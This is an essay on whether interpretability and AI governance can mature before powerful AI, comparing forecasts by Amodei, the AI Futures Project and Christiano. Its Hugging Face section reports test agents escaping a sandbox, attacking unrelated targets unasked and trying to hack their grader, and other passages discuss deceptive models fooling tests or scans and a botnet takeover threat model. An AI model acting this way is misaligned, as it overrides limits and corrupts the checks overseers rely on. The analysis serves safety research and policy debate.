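# Is There a Decade to Build Interpretability Tools and Governance Before Powerful AI?

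## Powerful AI, interpretability and governance, and how their dates compare

Modern AI models learn from data rather than following rules written by programmers, and the companies that build them cannot yet explain in detail why a model gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain this by examining what happens inside a model. Governance is the set of laws, regulators, auditors, company commitments and international agreements that constrain how companies develop AI. Both are unfinished, while AI capabilities have grown quickly, and some of the people who build the models expect systems better than the best human experts within a few years. Judging whether researchers and governments have a decade to finish their work before then, or far less, starts with comparing dates and being clear about what each one refers to.

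### The two estimates of April 2025

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave dates for both interpretability and powerful AI in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's inner workings with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its trajectory at the time, would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Taken at face value, these dates put the scan three to nine years after the arrival of such AI.

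However, "as soon as" marks the early end of a range, whereas the 5 to 10 years are a span within which Amodei expected success. Someone could hold both views and still think it more likely than not that the scan comes first, if the range for the geniuses extends far enough. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, October 2024) did allow for a much longer wait as well as for 2026, and Amodei kept a similar reservation when he wrote of one to two years in January 2026. Two other figures are easy to confuse with these estimates. Anthropic's goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 is a target, and a lower one than the full scan. The 5 to 10 years in *Machines of Loving Grace* are the years after the geniuses exist.

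Here, "arrival" means the date powerful AI first exists, even if only inside a company. "Readiness" means the date a given tool or institution works well enough for people to rely on it. The "window" is the time between now and arrival.

### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the common term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He listed six properties in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated them:

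1. The model is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, e.g. biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every interface available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
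3. It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world may slow it down.
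6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks independently, or collaborate as people do.

A system must have all six properties, so powerful AI arrives when the last of them is achieved. The last need not be the most intellectual. The fifth, running millions of copies, depends on hardware as much as on the model. Amodei expected computing clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027, but a company could conceivably have a capable enough model before it has the chips to run that many copies.

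Several of the properties are also hard to check, such as whether a model is more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in "most relevant fields". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author wishes Anthropic had made its prediction more precise, writes a version that events could falsify, and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027. The title uses "AGI" for what Amodei calls powerful AI.

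### Other milestones, and why their dates do not line up

AGI has no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists this among several popular definitions but rejects it, arguing that a definition limited to human cognitive tasks is not general.

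The most exact attempt at a definition sets a much lower bar than Amodei's. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call a system an AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, weight each at 10%, and adapt tests designed for people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. They state that they are not describing the combined knowledge and skills of all experts, so a system could score 100% and still be no match for a Nobel laureate. The score also wouldn't establish that the system can work alone for a week, because a definition built on psychological tests leaves out autonomous agency, as *Definitional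 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely replaced the term "AGI" with narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones and uses "research taste" to mean skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | What the system can do | The group's test |
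|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it does as much alone as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace the human researchers as well | Using 1% of the computing power, it shows the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the best one; it also passes the coding test |
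| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does the same jobs, and its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

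Under the group's later definition, a company reaches the first milestone, an automated coder, once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By the same logic, a company has a superhuman AI researcher once it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

TED-AI is the milestone closest to powerful AI, but the group's test lets it use up to half of the country's AI computing power to do a tenth of the jobs, whereas Amodei's millions of copies run on the resources that trained the model. The automated coder is much less similar. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median date for an automated coder and Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. The gap of about a year between Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and Amodei's "2026 or 2027" doesn't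 measure how far the two men disagree, because Kokotajlo's date is a median, Amodei's is the early end of his range, and software that writes all of a company's code may not surpass the best biologists. Powerful AI could arrive soon after an automated coder or much later. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three, which leaves 40% for a longer wait.

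The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades, as a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project shows. Respondents gave a median of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task. Their median for when all human occupations would become fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later, although one might expect the two answers to be close. Newspapers have also misreported forecasts. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct articles about its forecasts, including one in the Guardian. One of the mistakes was to imply that the group had been confident a milestone would be reached in 2027.

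### What interpretability researchers look for

A programmer can find the line of code that lets a food-delivery app's customers tip the driver, but no line of code explains why a model summarized a financial document as it did. The model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusted until the outputs were good. Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder and a pioneer of interpretability, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares questioning a model to find out whether it is deceptive to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. Such questioning is of limited help, because a deceptive model could give a deceptive answer.

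The smallest unit of study is the neuron, a value that the model computes from other values and that rises when certain patterns occur in the input. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image-recognition models found neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a car. They could also trace the connections between neurons. The car neuron used wheel neurons for the area beneath the car and combined their values with other visual signals.

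Language models proved harder to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers turned to them in 2021, they found some neurons that each responded to a single concept, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. This happens because of superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns. The activity of *n* neurons is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a concept is a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. As long as few concepts are active at once, the small overlaps between directions do little harm to the model's performance, but they make it much harder to interpret the neurons one by one.

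Researchers call a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept a feature. To find features they use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that they train on the activity of the first. It converts the list of neuron values, *x*, into a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. In its standard form, training minimises

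error = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*)

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list, the entries of *f* are zero or positive, and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises having many entries active together, and under that pressure individual entries tend to settle on individual concepts.

Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating. An AI system helped label them. Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total. Researchers can also use features to change a model's behavior. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

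A feature shows which concept is active in a model. To learn how the model uses that concept, researchers look for circuits, which are connected sets of features that carry out one or more steps of a computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature. A circuit for "located within" then activates a Texas feature, and another circuit combines Texas with "capital" to activate Austin. The Texas step is interesting because the model could have answered correctly just by memorising that Dallas and Austin go together.

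The technique comes from two Anthropic papers of March 2025. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the first as introducing graphs that trace the steps from a prompt to a response, and the second as applying the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features inside the model. In one test from the second paper, included in lecture slides by Adhikari, researchers replace the Texas feature with an alternative such as California. If the circuit is real, the answer should change to Sacramento. In April 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

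### What governance covers

Governance ranges from a company's own commitments, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, to statutes, licensing bodies, outside audits, chip export controls, and treaties. Amodei divides these measures into voluntary actions by companies and government actions that bind everyone. He considers both necessary but wants the binding measures to be as light as possible. Each measure has its own readiness date, and a statute in force is not ready if the regulator has no staff who can examine a model. Governance also depends in part on interpretability. In April 2025 Amodei opposed any legal duty to scan models because the practice was too undeveloped for it to be clear what a law should require. He proposed instead that companies be required to disclose their safety practices, a rule that legislatures can write before scanning methods are developed.

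### Comparing the dates

Since arrival and readiness are both uncertain, comparing one best guess with another is not enough. What matters is the chance that readiness comes first. For each year *t*, take the probability that powerful AI arrives in that year, multiply it by the probability that the tools were ready before it, and add up the results:

P(readiness first) = Σ P(arrival in *t*) × P(readiness before *t*)

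To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose that readiness is equally likely to come in each of the six years from 2030 to 2035, in line with Amodei's range, and that arrival has a 25% chance of coming in each of 2027, 2029, 2032 and 2037.

| Arrival year | Chance of arrival | Chance that tools are ready before | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
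| 2032 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/12 |
| 2037 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The products add up to 1/3. Now suppose arrival is delayed by two years in every case, to 2029, 2031, 2034 and 2039. The chances of being ready beforehand become 0, 1/6, 4/6 and 1, and the total rises to 11/24, or about 46%. All of the gain comes from the two middle cases, because two more years are still too few in the earliest case and readiness was already certain in the latest. Bringing readiness forward by two years has the same effect as delaying arrival, because the result depends only on which date comes first. Two years is a realistic figure, since Amodei argued that a lead of one or two years over China could decide whether the scan essentially works when it is needed.

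Before using a published forecast in the formula, one has to convert its milestone and check whether it already allows for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project clarified in August 2026 that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so the effect of any law that slows development has to be added. If safety requires both a working scan and a regulator able to act on its results, the relevant readiness date is when the later of the two is ready, and the chance of being ready before powerful AI is the same or lower than if only one were required. However, a single readiness date understates the value of partial progress. Amodei expects every advance in interpretability to improve the odds somewhat, well before the scan is complete.

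A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the two dates are independent, meaning that learning the arrival date would not change our estimate of the readiness date. This assumption fails if AI brings both dates forward. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), singles out the use of AI in AI research as an especially consequential development, and the AI Futures Project judges that AI has begun to accelerate progress by a non-negligible amount. AI may speed up safety research too. Anthropic has built an automated alignment researcher, a team of parallel Claude agents that propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. Its developers tested the agents on how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, and suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research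 into hours. This is a hope about what more agents could do on one type of problem, and it does not establish that interpretability research will speed up as much.

In the invented example, the probability that the tools come first can be anywhere from 25% to 50% if the yearly chances for arrival and readiness stay the same but the two dates can depend on each other in any way. It falls to 25% if the earliest readiness dates always accompany the earliest arrivals, because tools finished in 2030 come too late for a system that arrived in 2027. It reaches 50% if the tools are ready by 2031 whenever powerful AI arrives in 2032. In practice, AI assistance would also change the yearly chances, by an amount that depends on how companies divide their automated researchers between making models more capable and finding out how they work.

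## The view that powerful AI is a year or two away and safeguards must be hurried

Amodei has argued since 2024 that powerful AI could be very near, and since April 2025 that researchers and governments must hurry to have safeguards ready for it. His predicted dates have changed little in that time, but he has gone from proposing extra research and disclosure rules to proposing a legal limit on how quickly companies may use AI to build better AI.

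### Why testing from outside is not enough

Amodei starts from the premise that the forces behind AI progress are too powerful for anyone to stop it, but that people can change the order in which they build things and how they introduce them. In April 2025 he doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down to address risks, given how much money AI could make, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. If he was right, asking for more time was of little use, and the best remaining option was to build the safety tools sooner.

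Amodei also argues that watching how a model behaves can't rule out deception, since a deceptive model could behave well only during tests. Training may add to the problem, since it can reward a model for appearing well behaved, whether or not it is. He therefore wants interpretability to work like a test set, the examples that researchers hold back during training because a model's score on examples it has already seen proves little. This requires companies to keep the interpretability scan separate from training. If a company trained a model to look good on the scan, the model might pass without being any safer. Even scanning repeatedly during one training run and adjusting the training after each result would gradually leak information about the scan into the model.

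Amodei expects powerful AI to be central to the economy and national security, and to act so autonomously that he finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how it works. He concludes that interpretability tools must mature before companies deploy such systems.

The argument shows that behavior tests need a supplement, but not that the supplement must be interpretability, which Amodei accepts is one tool among several. In April 2025 he also lacked strong evidence that the danger was real. Experiments had shown that models could deceive people under somewhat artificial conditions, but nobody had caught a model scheming for power in a realistic setting. Amodei could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical case compelling and with those who found it laughable. He expected that any conclusive evidence of the danger would most likely come from interpretability.

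### Spending a lead on safety

In the same essay, Amodei proposed three ways to improve the odds. The first was more interpretability research. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, adding that Anthropic would otherwise try to turn the field into a commercial advantage. The second was laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. The third was for the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, partly to give interpretability research more time.

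Export controls on chips could give interpretability research more time by extending the American lead over China. Without them, Amodei expected the two countries to reach powerful AI together. If that happens, neither will feel able to wait. If democratic countries are one or two years ahead, they can delay powerful AI for part of that time to work on interpretability and still build it first. Amodei thought well-enforced controls could provide such a lead. He also thought a year or two was long enough to matter, because only a year before he wrote, researchers could neither trace a model's reasoning nor pick out millions of concepts inside it.

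By Amodei's own dates, however, the lead would be too short in the earliest cases. If powerful AI is possible in 2027 and the United States uses a full two-year lead to slow down, powerful AI arrives in 2029, a year before the earliest date he gives for the scan, and China has caught up. The plan works better if powerful AI isn't possible until 2029 or so, or if a partly finished scan already catches most faults. It also requires American companies to slow down together just when their product is becoming most valuable. Amodei thought such a slowdown "just barely possible", and only if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged.

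### How his dates have moved

Since October 2024, Amodei has given at least five estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. The two most recent estimates below come from podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and from Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| When he spoke | His estimate | What it means in calendar years |
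|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Possibly 2026, possibly much later | 2026 at the earliest |
| April 2025 | As soon as 2026 or 2027 | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| January 2026 | As little as one to two years away, possibly much further | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
| February 2026 | A hunch of one to two years, maybe one to three; 90% within ten years | Early 2027 to early 2029; 90% by early 2036 |
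| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The earliest date in Amodei's forecast slipped by about a year over twenty months, so the predicted wait got shorter, but by less than the time that passed. He bases the forecast mainly on scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better at almost every measurable skill as companies add computing power and training tasks.

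The interview is the most informative of these sources because it includes probabilities. Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident that powerful AI would arrive within ten years. He reserved about 5% for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He gave another 5% to the chance that AI masters tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, but falls short on tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later he put the ten-year figure at 95% or 99%, which suggests that the 90% is rough. He was far less sure of the short dates, which he called a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing".

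If these numbers are right, there is about an even chance that powerful AI takes more than three years to arrive, and at most a one in ten chance that it takes more than ten. A full decade of preparation is therefore unlikely on his view, but we can't be certain that the time to prepare will run out by 2028.

Amodei's record on short-term predictions is mixed. In 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some other places, and that people had misread it as a claim about replacing 90% of programmers. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, still judged the prediction "clearly wrong" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly because Amodei had overestimated how quickly other companies would adopt the tools. Mowshowitz added that people who expected little from AI coding had been further off.

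### From disclosure rules to binding tests

Until early 2026 Amodei asked governments mainly for transparency. In January he thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but he wanted clearer evidence of imminent danger first. In February he told Patel that such evidence might appear later that year, and that legislators should then act very fast, for example by requiring filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons. He had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because ten years was "an eternity" given how soon he expected powerful AI. He said that with a hundred years to adjust, society would get used to AI as it had to explosives and video cameras, and would develop rules by trial and error, but he feared there was no time for that.

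By June Amodei thought the risks had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously advanced AI could threaten computer security. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would be able to block a release if the results were bad enough. He compared this to how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

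He defended the delay by arguing that a law written before the risks were clear would probably have demanded the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy. When a company sets rigid requirements in advance, he wrote, the ones that matter little can easily end up taking 95% of the effort, and some of the biggest risks may be left out. A statute is much harder to revise than a company's policy.

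This worry is reasonable but fits badly with his forecast. If Congress needs several years to act and powerful AI may be one or two years away, a government that waits for clear evidence will probably legislate too late. Amodei knew that critics of his January essay had made this point. In June he conceded that the measures he had backed until then were "not enough". He said they had felt like all that was possible, because policymakers who looked only at what AI could already do saw something like a new consumer app. He feared that governments were still at least a year behind.

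### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The agents escaped their sandbox, an environment with no connection to the outside world, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*). That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

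The damage was small, but Amodei asked readers to imagine a group of more capable agents with the same disregard for instructions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His estimate assumes that the agents become more skilled while their behavior and the world's defences stay the same, so it describes what could happen if companies fail to respond. He also warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, since less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

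The incident supplied some of the evidence that Amodei had lacked in 2025. He had expected it to come from a scan of AI models' inner workings, but it came from what the agents did. He had also wanted interpretability to be ready before companies deployed powerful AI, and his June proposal let the government block a release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a check just before release would have come too late.

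### Pacing

Amodei changed his mind about slowing down partly because of the incident and partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said in June that AI was already speeding up the company's work but that full recursive self-improvement was "not there yet". By September, Amodei believed that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

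His answer, which he called "pacing", was for companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

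Amodei had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considered current models a "gold mine" of information about what can go wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability and longer testing among the ways he wanted companies to use a slowdown. He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In 2025 he had hoped to use a lead of about that length, but he now wanted to gain the time through coordination, with the United States keeping its lead.

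In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first principle would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. This addresses the gap that the July incident exposed. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), by then Amodei also wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas in February he would have accepted a well-designed federal standard that states could not depart from.

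Under the speed limit, a company that had built a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" he wanted. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could continue working with older models during each wait. The voluntary measure is therefore far too short to achieve Amodei's aim, and he described it as only a first small step.

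Anthropic also made larger sacrifices. It postponed starting to train its next generation of models from November to January, and Constantin reports that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of its capabilities research. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

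### Anthropic's stake in the argument

Amodei runs Anthropic, which gains if investors believe powerful AI is close. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed to this tension in September, after Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a share sale. (The article also wrongly calls the July incident a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, when Hugging Face was the target.) A photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) records that Anthropic went public on 19 November, which was eleven days before the second pacing essay appeared. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. He replies that the public worries about AI because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them.

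Amodei's forecast could be true even if he has a motive to exaggerate, and Anthropic's spending is a better guide to whether he believes it. Patel asked him why a company that expected powerful AI within a few years wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that even if he is right about the technology, the trillions in revenue might take another one, two or even five years to arrive, while a company must reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If he bought computing power on the assumption that revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and it reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. This is a good explanation, and Mowshowitz largely accepted it. But it also means that Anthropic's spending can't confirm the forecast, because a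 company that expected powerful AI several years later would have reason to be just as cautious.

A harder problem for Amodei is that Anthropic is one of the forces he calls unstoppable. Lawfare quotes the company describing its position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. Amodei believes that good practices then spread to competitors in a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match the commitment to embedded evaluators. But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

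Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade, because Anthropic draws its rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and he thinks its safety practices are still woefully inadequate. He adds that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set a good example without being the leader. Amodei thinks this works less well from behind, and points out that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Whether the bet is worth making depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back and how much its rivals would then slow down, and Amodei estimates neither.

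### Whether companies can build powerful AI safely

Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in the November essay: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing this could be done safely.

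Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the last point without explaining why Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how he would find out in time if it couldn't. The promise to stop means little without an answer to the second question, because a company under commercial pressure needs to know in advance what evidence would make it stop.

Amodei's answer, as far as he gives one, is that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the company is willing to hold it back, so the risk is not a fixed probability. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. This is a good reply to anyone who regards disaster as a matter of luck, but it does not meet Mowshowitz's objection, because people's choices can affect a risk even if no available choice makes it small enough. Amodei himself expected in 2025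 that reliable tools for looking inside a model would take another 5 to 10 years. His confidence that companies can build powerful AI safely within a few years must therefore rest on partial tools, on other safety methods, or on gaining more time.

Mowshowitz also wants to know which of the three reasons matters most to Amodei. If Amodei mainly fears that China would build powerful AI first, he should support a pause that included every country able to build it. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose even that, and wants him to say so.

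## The view that a decade must be created by slowing development

The AI Futures Project favours an international pause, which Mowshowitz suspects Amodei would oppose. Its researchers agree with Amodei that powerful AI is close, but they think making it safe will take many years, far more than companies can gain by slowing down on their own. They moved their forecasts forward and then, in a November 2026 statement that Mowshowitz quotes, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

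Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains where the group disagrees with Amodei. The group does not believe that researchers will know within a year or two how to align superintelligence, which means getting an AI far more capable than humans to pursue what humans intend. In its view, the slowdown would have to last many years, and the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so the United States probably needs a deal with China.

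The group also modelled how long Amodei's own proposals would delay AI development. If companies applied a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to every improvement in their models from January 2027, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about 2 months later and TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the 2-to-3-day figure is slightly too low, but all of them are far below both Häggström's upper limit for the waiting period and the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants.

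### Christiano's case for pausing now

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of AI taking over within that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies go as fast as they can.

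His view rests partly on AI's progress in mathematics. In a Toronto lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more advances in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

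Christiano wants companies to pause before AI takes over their research because he doubts that they could pause later. Suppose a company builds a very powerful model and then holds it back for safety. Its security is too weak to stop a country such as China from stealing the model or the methods for building it. Once a rival has them, the company has to keep going, even if it sees its own models going wrong. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

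This gives the pause a clear condition for ending, which many proposals lack. Better security would not make the models safe, though. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, so the benefit of security is the ability to slow down again later. His estimate also leaves a two in three chance that superintelligence takes more than a year, but companies would need the security in that case too.

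### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed plan for gaining a whole decade is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a fictional history published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the main events:

1. In 2029 the American president proposes joint limits on AI and China accepts. Both governments fear job losses and AI that nobody controls. China also fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first.
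2. Owners of large data centres, and the chip factories and suppliers behind them, declare their big purchases and sales. They start with companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Each country inspects the other's sites. By the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.
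3. Meanwhile companies stop all new training runs. They can go on serving customers with existing models, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new ones.
4. Research restarts in 2030, with most of the world now taking part. Companies publish almost all of it, while customers' use of the models stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
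5. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments stop companies from going further.
6. In 2040, after five years of safety research, regulators gradually loosen the limits and companies start a careful move towards superintelligence.

Neither government has to trust the other, because chips are hard to hide. A few companies design them, a few factories make them, and most of them sit in huge data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and use customer records to find most of the old ones. He says governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

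The agreement also needs a way to deter cheating. If it collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more computing power than at the start, perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much, and could race faster than before. In the scenario, they deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival can easily destroy or disable them, so a government that breaks the deal loses the computing power it gained under it.

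### What the added decade is for

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why he wants so much time. Like Amodei, he fears that a capable AI could hide the wrong goals. If it did, researchers couldn't simply find the problem, fix it and test again. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design, and these delays would add up.

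In his plan, researchers first control the AIs by keeping them in secure data centres, having independently trained AIs watch one another, and paying teams to try to defeat the defences. They then use interpretability, better data and new training methods to make expert-level AIs honest and cooperative. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment and eventually design systems that people can understand much better or even prove safe.

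Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. With a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, he finds it plausible that the work would take a few years. The most important task is therefore to make the first research AIs trustworthy, because all later work depends on theirs. Amodei's estimate of 2030 to 2035 for the interpretability scan fits this schedule fairly well, since governments in the scenario don't stop at expert-level AI until 2035. If the scan came near 2035, however, companies would have spent several years training increasingly strong models without it.

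### Where its authors expect it to fail

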